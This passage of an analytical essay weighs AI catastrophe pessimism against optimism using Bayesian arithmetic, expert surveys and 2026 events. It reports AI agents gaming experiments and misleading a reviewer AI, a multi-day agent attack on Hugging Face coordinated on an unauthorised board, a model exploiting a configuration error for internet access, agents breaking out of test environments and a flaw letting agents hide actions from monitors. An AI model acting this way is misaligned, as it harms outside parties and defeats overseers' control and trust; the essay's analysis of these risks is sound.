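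Pessimists also use different standards for alignment. Harms argues that training on human approval cannot produce true alignment because people are sometimes wrong. In his example, if slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to defend slavery. Yudkowsky has said that the alignment he calls difficult is much more basic: "please don't disassemble literally everyone". A model with a slaveholder's morals would be terrible but could still meet that standard, so Harms's example is weak evidence for extinction and better evidence for a future in which people survive under bad rulers.

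### AI that does alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working through an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct bad behaviour in models. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, including deception, seeking power and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

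For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents never saw the test questions. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that the method covered:

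(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. A model that went from 40 to 85 out of 100, for example, would have closed 75 percent of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had not been working towards. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

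The agents beat 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. Their check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since it would have missed a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

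In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had covered 65 percent of the distance to a perfect score, against 72 percent for the released model. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges it. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first, in which the researchers withheld one test.

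To optimists, these results suggest that developers can correct bad behaviour they can measure, that the corrections extend beyond the tests used to find that behaviour, and that AI can already help. The results also bear on Harms's claim that training makes a model learn accidental features of its examples along with the intended lesson. If the model had learned mostly accidental features, the gains should have disappeared on the unfamiliar tests.

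A pessimist can reply that most of the models were far too weak to be dangerous, and that good scores on such tests are likely even if alignment is hard. Harms argues that as AIs get smarter, they become harder to fool about whether they are being tested. Training such a system on tests might teach it only how to respond in tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research without a clear score, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. A developer might undo the improvements by later training the model for months to finish difficult jobs.

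The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. But the 2.4 percent counts only the cheating that another copy of Opus 4.8 noticed, so the true figure could be higher. Both sides can use this result, because the supervision worked, but on agents that were not trying hard to evade it.

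These experiments also test something Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021. He distinguished shallow thinking, which recombines things people have already said, from the deep thinking that real science needs. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers, and thought much the same of GPT-5 if it was a larger model of the same design. He would be surprised if a system that had "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" could do science, but he could not completely rule it out. He thought a system powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would also notice that the world contains humans, and itself.

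The agents of 2026 did not invent nanotechnology, and most of their work refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same known technique. Yudkowsky could reasonably call this work shallow. But if shallow thinking is enough to make progress on alignment, people can get more help from fairly safe systems than he expected. If the work needs deep thinking, then systems capable of it already exist and have so far not turned against anyone. Either would count only a little against his position while the research stays this close to published work.

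### The Hugging Face attack

The strongest evidence for the pessimists came a month earlier, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them.

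Giving her own opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. This is close to what pessimists mean by an instrumental pressure, which doesn't require agents to hate anyone or want power for its own sake.

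Harms predicted small-scale attempts to gain power in a review written before the attack, so the attack is better evidence for his view than if he had explained it only afterwards. The attack is harder to reconcile with the Bulldog's claim that trained models rarely slip up, since more than half the agents joined in. In a study by Anthropic, teams of AI agents likewise produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. This is a problem for the plan to have a large society of AIs check one another's work.

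Optimists can point out that the agents were trying to get a test score and had no long-term plan against people, and that people found out and stopped them. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. A commenter on the LessWrong page for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. The agents did not all behave the same way, but a few that behave well do not help much if an AI company's safety depends on every agent refusing.

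How much the attack should count depends on its cause, which nobody has fully established. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. If the agents learned to attack because of a flawed scoring rule, correcting the rule might solve the problem, and the attack would be only modest evidence that alignment is hard. The evidence would be much stronger if the behaviour returned after OpenAI corrected the rule.

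Suppose that, after an attack like this, a company tested its next model, found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and shelved it. A pessimist would notice that the company had failed to fix the problem despite having every reason to, which suggests that alignment is hard. An optimist would notice that people can detect such failures, since the tests caught this one before the public got the model. Both would be right, but the tests would be less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might be able to deliberately pass them while still misaligned.

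### Whether pessimists count only the bad news

Critics suspect pessimists of treating bad behaviour as proof while dismissing good behaviour as irrelevant. Harms gives them some grounds. He calls the Sakana program's behaviour, and an experiment in which Claude schemed to avoid unwanted training, "exactly the kinds of warning signs" that point towards ambitious AI. But he also says he would not believe language models were aligned even if no test had found bad behaviour, because human values are complex and fragile.

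Under Bayes' rule, anyone who counts failures as evidence must also count successes. If a clean result is equally likely in a hard world and an easy one, then so is a failure, and neither is evidence. But one can be stronger evidence than the other. In the first row of the earlier table, a failure is twice as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so it doubles the odds of doom, while a clean result cuts them by only a ninth. A pessimist who believes those numbers can reasonably react more strongly to failures than to clean results. Harms is being consistent if he means that clean tests would move him a little but leave him unconvinced, though not if he means that they would not move him at all.

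What he cannot do is keep a list of failures and leave out the clean results. With the same numbers, take ten independent tests.

| Results counted | Estimate, starting from 95% |
|---|---|
| Nine clean, one failure | 93% |
| Eight clean, two failures | 97% |
| Two failures, clean results ignored | 99% |

One more failure in ten tests is enough to turn evidence against doom into evidence for it, so people need to know how many tests a model passed as well as how many it failed. Newspapers rarely report the passes. Chen and colleagues give both numbers. The Hugging Face report covers one attack, and readers cannot tell how typical it was without knowing about the tests where agents behaved well.

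Optimists can make the opposite mistake. If a friendly chatbot counts as evidence that training works, an agent that breaks into a company must count as evidence that it doesn't. The Bulldog's concession about agency also weakens the evidence from friendly chatbots, because it means they had little opportunity to behave otherwise.

Suppose someone counts both of the summer's main findings, judging the research results two thirds as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, and the attack two and a half times as likely. Together, these judgments multiply the odds of doom by about 1.7. A pessimist who starts at 95 percent would rise to 97 percent, and someone who starts at 10 percent would rise to about 16 percent.

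## Whether companies and governments will respond competently

If an AI attacks a company and gets caught, people have a chance to respond. Pessimists expect companies and governments to waste that chance, and much of their near-certainty depends on this expectation. Some of them need this argument because they do not think alignment is exceptionally hard. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares called it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking the technical problem extraordinarily difficult. He considers it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, which might be harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or easier because people can observe their own minds.

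Even a problem of ordinary difficulty could kill everyone if people had too little time to solve it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares wrote that he expected alignment to be just hard enough that nobody would manage it between the first team having a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one. He was not expecting "a feat of herculean difficulty".

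Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the length of the wait. Suppose that researchers who have such a system to study would have an even chance of aligning it within five years, and an even chance again in every five years after that. Their chance of success within t years is then

1 − (1/2)^(t/5)

| Time before somebody deploys an unaligned AGI | Chance that researchers finish first | Chance that they do not |
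|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 93% |
| 3 years | 34% | 66% |
| 20 years | 94% | 6% |

The technical problem is equally hard in every row. The wait depends on whether companies can hold back while their rivals do the same, and whether governments can make them.

Bensinger has played down this part of the case, writing that the argument for ruin does not mostly rest on strong claims about society, and that MIRI doubts governments more than other people do possibly because it expects AI to improve so fast. But faster progress also makes it harder for governments to respond competently, because one that takes three years to pass a good law can act in time if AI improves slowly but not if it improves in months.

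Yudkowsky, too, thinks competence would not be enough. He told Ngo in 2021 that people would be "VASTLY safer" if only two centralized actors could ever build AGI, but that even then he would not put the chance of survival above 50 percent (Ngo and Yudkowsky). His doubts about institutions therefore help raise his estimate of catastrophe from likely to nearly certain, but they do not explain all of his pessimism.

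### Why sensible people leave things broken

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that institutions predictably fail at important problems even when a good response is available. Yudkowsky set out the idea in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). One of his examples is the treatment of babies whose intestines cannot absorb food. American hospitals fed them through a vein with a mixture based on soybean oil, which could damage their livers. Doctors in Europe had a fish-oil mixture that seemed much safer, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it.

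Nobody wanted the babies to suffer, but in Yudkowsky's account, failures like this last when the people who could fix them would gain little from doing so, when the people who know the answer cannot convince those who decide, or when a system is broken in so many places that nobody can repair it alone. Economists call a situation an equilibrium if no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and some equilibria are terrible for everyone in them.

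Competition between AI companies may be one obstacle to a competent response. The head of a company might sincerely want the whole industry to slow down, but if she slows down alone, she loses customers and a less careful rival builds the dangerous system anyway. If her rivals all reason the same way, every company keeps going.

The FDA approved the fish-oil mixture in July 2018, within a year of the book's publication. Bad equilibria can end, though this one ended too late for many of the babies. Pessimists who expect AI to improve quickly can accept that institutions eventually correct their mistakes and still think the corrections will come too late.

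Inadequacy, the fifth premise of Bensinger's argument, is about breakthroughs not arriving in time. Without it, his argument describes only what happens if nobody finds a way out. He conceded that MIRI had never written a full defence of this premise, and said the organisation was much more interested in changing the situation than in describing it. Most of the evidence that he, Yudkowsky and Soares offered in 2021 and 2022 came from the COVID pandemic.

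### Tests and lockdowns

When Ngo asked how governments would react to AI, Yudkowsky said his simplest guess was "They don't." He expected them to prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before anyone defaulted. He thought that guess was more than 50 percent likely to be right about any single government, such as the American or British one, but he was not sure it was for governments in general.

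If a government did react, Soares expected "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", in a form nobody could predict. Early in the COVID pandemic, for example, the FDA barred hospitals from using their own tests because some might give wrong results. But the official tests were also giving wrong results at the time, and the shortage of testing was about to do far more harm. Soares added that the US government had confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned citizens not to use any.

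Ngo asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted them. "I didn't even realize that was an option!" he wrote, since he had expected the virus to spread through everyone unchecked. Ngo suggested that people could just as well conclude that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. Ngo answered that he was not predicting it, but pointing out that Yudkowsky picked the pessimistic interpretation of each event.

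Ngo's criticism is fair. A rule that governments will do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way fits almost anything they do, so their foolish decisions give it little support. The ban on hospital tests is also strange evidence that governments will be reckless about AI, because the FDA's mistake was too much caution. If a regulator held up every new AI model for a year over minor faults, its incompetence might save lives. Carlsmith made this point in his exchange with Soares, noting that people are often suspicious of new or ethically strange technology and react strongly to small incidents such as accidents with self-driving cars.

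Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that governments this cautious would also have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. They did not agree on one. One possible explanation is that the law already required the FDA to approve tests, while no agency had a comparable veto over most virus experiments. If officials are cautious mainly where they already have the power to refuse permission, they were less likely to be cautious about AI, because in 2021 nobody needed permission to train a model.

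### The practice run

Soares saw the COVID pandemic as a rehearsal for AI. In early 2021, after COVID had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he told people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He said that only about half a dozen scientists supported the biological research he wanted to stop, whereas enormous companies support AI. If the world could not stop that research even after COVID, he did not expect it to control AI.

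Soares also offered to bet on his prediction. He asked whether governments would stop gain-of-function research conclusively and everywhere, and whether anyone would build the systems to develop and deliver vaccines quickly. "Lol no," he wrote to Carlsmith, who found the example fairly compelling. In October 2022, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares reported that his movement had achieved approximately nothing despite valiant effort.

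Several readers disputed this. One asked which campaigns anybody had run. A British reader had concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence, and wondered why Soares's experience was so different. Another listed threats governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, the September 11 attacks, loose nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, and asteroids. Bensinger replied that AGI was much harder than any of these, so a plan that relied on governments needed at least one to perform better than any government ever had. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said the best counterargument he had heard was that a government can fail at one problem and succeed at a harder one. On that view, COVID was a single example, and left perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI.

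Soares was right that no worldwide ban would come. But by early 2025 President Trump was preparing a crackdown on risky virus research, which The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* covers. In May he ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until they had a new policy. In August his health department began winding down almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that drug companies had developed fastest during the pandemic. The pandemic did change American policy on the research, five years late, but vaccine policy moved further from what Soares wanted.

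### Accidents that changed policy

Soares told Carlsmith that civilization's response to every warning shot is to "squander it completely." Carlsmith suggested looking at nuclear power. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody directly, yet American regulators approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. High costs and weak demand for electricity were part of the reason, but there was also a backlash, which Soares would have expected the industry's money to prevent. France, however, went on building reactors. Giving up nuclear power removes most of a country's own risk, but a country that gives up AI is still in danger if another keeps developing it.

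Yudkowsky's best example of cooperation also followed a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. He treated this as the most cooperation anyone could expect and called it "lost social technology from a lost golden age". He thought it obvious that the United States and Russia could not set up such a line today if they did not already have one.

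Carlsmith and Soares also imagined a far worse warning, in which a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Carlsmith expected research bans and even threats to bomb the data centres of countries that broke them. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such an attack very unlikely, because few AIs would be strong enough to do so much damage and too weak to kill everyone.

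He expected the people in charge to behave more like the characters in *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about the absurdities of army life, than like the heroes of *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his scenarios, a company finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing. Safety staff warn that the retraining has hidden the problem, and nobody listens. Carlsmith thought that the head of a leading company who saw such a plan would react much more strongly, though he was less sure how they would react to subtler signs. He also expected long delays between building a system and giving it power, because organizations are slow and afraid of new things.

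One reader of the essay on warning shots suggested a middle course, in which an incident persuades the leading companies to slow down before any law changes. The slowdown might give safety researchers a couple more years. This forecast is closer than any other from that time to what AI companies did in 2026, except for the length of the delay.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. *Inadequate Equilibria* would lead a reader to expect roughly this, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its rivals remain free to continue.

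The Hugging Face attack in July then gave the companies a reason to stop that was unrelated to their promises. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic also paused some of its training. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

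OpenAI spent the September pause on security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

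Soares had predicted that a warning shot probably would not "even make a dent" in the momentum of AI research. This one did, since a leading company twice stopped some of its most valuable work without being legally required to. But the repairs made it harder for agents to escape and did not address whether they would try. An 11-day delay also allows very little extra research. Adding it to the six-month wait in the earlier example would raise the chance of finishing alignment in time from 6.7 to 7.1 percent.

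His prediction about researchers was less accurate. He had expected psychological pressure to keep them believing in their work, and a reader of his essay mentioned a betting market that gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Yet by September more than 1,000 research staff had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter to the US government. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves. Some of the signatories were probably worried before July, so the letter does not show how many people changed their minds because of the attack.

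### What governments did

On September 29 six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, including for hacking attempts, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have a board committee review the results. The measures are sensible, but the accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

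The same day, Trump ordered officials to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The change applies to all AI, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence that pessimists fear. Yudkowsky could fairly count it as a strange reaction that nobody would have predicted.

Other parts of the government were tougher. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. In October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says companies are responsible if their products hack a website, and that the group is considering whether to make them report incidents. He cites as an example Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department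 during tests. The task force has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. Critics in Congress told reporters that it was no substitute for enforceable rules (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

More than four months after the attack, the federal government was still deciding whether to require companies to report future attacks. Trump said in November that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports both positions.

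Diplomacy went better than Yudkowsky had expected. He had allowed that two governments might hold cabinet-level talks. In September the United States and China agreed to regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to the nuclear hotline. The agreement came within three months of the Hugging Face attack.

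On November 11 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China were still setting up their AI dialogue. He expected them to share good ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Eight days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, though neither government put this in a written statement. Chinese state media said Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

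A warning channel between the United States and China lets each country tell the other about an accident, but it does not limit what either builds. The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Yudkowsky told Ngo that deep cooperation between the two countries before a disaster would be unprecedented, and agreements of this kind fall well short of that.

Europe has the strongest legal powers. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before any serious AI accident, which is the kind of preparation Yudkowsky thought governments would probably neglect. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, and have a model taken off the European market. The usefulness of these powers depends on whether the Commission is willing to use them against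 American companies, and it has less power over models that companies train elsewhere and use only internally.

A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue.

### How the forecasts did

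| Forecast | What happened by late November 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021: the US government will probably not prepare for AGI any better than it did for pandemics | Voluntary accord, an investigation and a task force; no binding federal safety law | Mostly right |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: the US and Russia could no longer set up a new hotline | The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents | Too pessimistic about such agreements, if the channel works |
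| Yudkowsky, 2021: no deep US-China cooperation before a disaster | Talks, and an unwritten understanding about military AI | Right so far |
| Soares, 2021: pressure from rivals will push companies past their own doubts | Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it and OpenAI later paused some training | Right in February, less so in the summer |
| Soares, 2021: a warning shot will hardly slow AI research | OpenAI paused twice; the second pause lasted 11 days | Right about the size of the effect, wrong about the reaction |
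| Soares, 2021: no conclusive worldwide ban on gain-of-function research | US funding limits in 2025; no worldwide ban | Right |
| Carlsmith, 2021: small incidents can cause a strong backlash | Investigations, the staff letter and calls in Congress for a ban; few new binding rules | Right about opinion, not yet about law |

The pessimists predicted American law most accurately and the feelings of people inside the companies least accurately. They also underestimated how quickly rival governments would talk to each other. Soares can reply that the attack killed nobody and so was too mild to be a fair test of his critics' hopes. But he had predicted that people would waste whatever warning they got, so even a modest response counts a little against him.

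The mixed response of 2026 should raise or lower an estimate of ruin depending on whether it was more likely in an incompetent world or a competent one. In the earlier example with six requirements for survival, somebody who gave the world a 10 percent chance of being competent, and gave an incompetent world a 50 percent chance of meeting each requirement, would put ruin at about 91 percent. If they judged the 2026 response twice as likely in a competent world as in an incompetent one, their estimate would fall to 85 percent. If they judged it half as likely, because a competent government would have had mandatory incident reports by autumn, their estimate would rise to 95 percent.

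## Model error, expert disagreement and the pessimists' track record

The response of 2026 may move an estimate of ruin down to 85 percent or up to 95, but both figures assume that survival depends on the six requirements behind them. That assumption may be wrong, since Soares's fuller list could leave out an easy way to survive, and Yudkowsky's theory of planners could fail to fit the systems that companies end up building. Forecasters use the term "model uncertainty" for the chance that a whole argument is wrong, in addition to any doubts within it.

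Critics can suspect that the pessimists' argument has a flaw without being able to identify it. Pessimists can hardly object, since they dismiss alignment plans on much the same grounds. Soares does allow that the argument may have an unknown flaw, but he counts this among the few remaining ways to survive, which he gives a combined chance of less than 10 percent. Critics think an untested argument about an event with no precedent can't justify 90 percent confidence.

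### Inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that sure of the result, because programmers write bugs and people who run websites swap two candidates' numbers far more often than once in a billion times. Nearly all of the chance that the incumbent loses therefore comes from the possibility that the model is broken.

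His real example was a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance were 10^4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well have been right. But biologists do not think cells formed by proteins falling together at random, so the calculation was almost irrelevant to whether God made them.

Someone who loses faith in a model should go back to what they would have believed without it, which is not always 50 percent. Alexander's exception is a lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and worrying that the lottery might be rigged does not change it, because it is no likelier to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The estimate therefore needs two parts:

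P(doom) = P(argument sound) × P(doom if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(doom if unsound)

Suppose a pessimist thinks doom is 99 percent likely if her argument is sound and 30 percent likely if it is not, and gives the argument an 80 percent chance of being sound. Her estimate should be

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.85

To get past 90 percent, she would have to be about 87 percent confident that the argument was sound, or 92 percent if she thought a sound argument made doom only 95 percent likely. Yampolskiy puts doom at 99.9 percent. If he also thought it 30 percent likely even if his argument was wrong, he could allow at most about one chance in 700 that he had made a mistake somewhere.

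### The reply that doom is likely anyway

Pessimists can accept the formula and dispute the 30 percent. They might say that companies are racing to build something smarter than people with no agreed plan for controlling it, and that this is frightening even if one disregards everything MIRI has written. Yudkowsky made a related point to Ngo in 2021. He thought it entirely reasonable to suspect that another surprising revolution would come before AGI, but not to expect one that happened to bring the benefits people needed. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball has come up 37.

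The table shows how much the outside figure matters, with doom at 99 percent if the argument is sound.

| Chance of doom if the argument is unsound | Estimate with 80% trust in the argument | Trust needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% |
| 30% | 85% | 87% |
| 60% | 91% | 77% |

If the pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent even if her argument is wrong, she can have considerable doubt about the argument and still reach an overall estimate above 90 percent. But 60 percent is already a very high estimate, and she has to defend it without the arguments she has set aside. If she supports it by saying that most possible goals are fatal to people, or that a misaligned AI would surely win, she is counting part of the original argument twice.

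She might also have several arguments, as Bensinger says most people who expect ruin do. If two independent arguments each have a 70 percent chance of being sound, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one is. If she puts the risk at 30 percent when neither is sound, her estimate comes to about 93 percent. This calculation requires that the arguments can fail separately, but the pessimists' arguments mostly share the premise that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity. If that premise had an 85 percent chance of being true, adding more arguments that rely on it could not raise her trust that at least one is sound above 85 percent.

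### What researchers say when asked

People who know a lot about AI and have no attachment to MIRI's theory are one source of an outside figure. AI Impacts, the research group whose table of risk estimates includes Soares and Critch, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

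The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more, and he concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to rely on.

The published figures also limit how many researchers could agree with Soares. Across three versions of the question, 1,489 people gave an average answer of 18.2 percent. About 51 percent of them answered at least 10 percent, and 26 percent answered at least 25 percent. Even if everyone else gave the lowest answer their group allows, at most about 14 percent of respondents could have answered 90 percent or above. The true share is probably much smaller.

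The earlier rounds are now useful mainly for showing how opinion moved. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and put the main question to some of them. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists two other wordings, one about people failing to control advanced AI and one with a 100-year limit. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

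Critics of these surveys mostly think the numbers are too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only about a tenth of those invited responded to the latest survey, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts says people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings. Correcting for the bias Dietterich describes would widen the gap between the typical researcher's estimate and those of the near-certain pessimists.

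The sample could also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, because those companies publish less than they used to. The survey also predates the events of 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, only 34 percent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two groups answered different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

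People can want to slow AI development, or have other worries about it, and still think catastrophe is unlikely. When researchers asked more than 4,000 people who work on AI an open-ended question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern (Portfolio).

### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The median forecast was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters (the participants with strong forecasting records). Most participants answered before ChatGPT existed, so these figures are also dated.

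In the spring of 2026 the institute asked a newer panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg's journalists called the institute's polls the best attempt they knew of to answer such questions. In an article Insider.gr published in Greek, they wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is "probably not", but that the odds are disturbingly high.

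Expert panels give much higher probabilities for milder disasters. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A large cyberattack could meet that definition and leave nearly everyone alive.

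### Panels that were too slow

Pessimists answer that these people have repeatedly underestimated AI, and the record supports this. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which they gave this an even chance moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. By the end of 2024 it had moved to 2042. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought it less than 10 percent likely that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores.

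How far this should raise their estimates of doom depends on where they went wrong. Suppose an expert reached 3 percent by assuming a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and a 6 percent chance of doom if it does. If she now becomes certain that AGI will arrive by then, her estimate doubles to 6 percent. A superforecaster who reached 0.38 percent by giving AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving would rise to 3.8 percent. Faster progress also leaves less time for alignment research, so the chance of doom once AGI arrives should go up too, but that chance would have to rise fifteenfold to bring the expert's estimate to 90 percent.

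The researchers' median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and their expected date for human-level machines moved five years closer. The pessimists can fairly say that the experts have been moving towards them, though another doubling would bring the median only to 20 percent.

Both sets of answers should also be taken lightly because the researchers probably have no settled view of the future. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task, though the two questions are similar. Their 10 percent for doom may be just as sensitive to wording, so the surveys are a poor basis for telling 5 percent from 20. It seems less likely that different wording would raise the typical answer to 90.

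### Yudkowsky's misses

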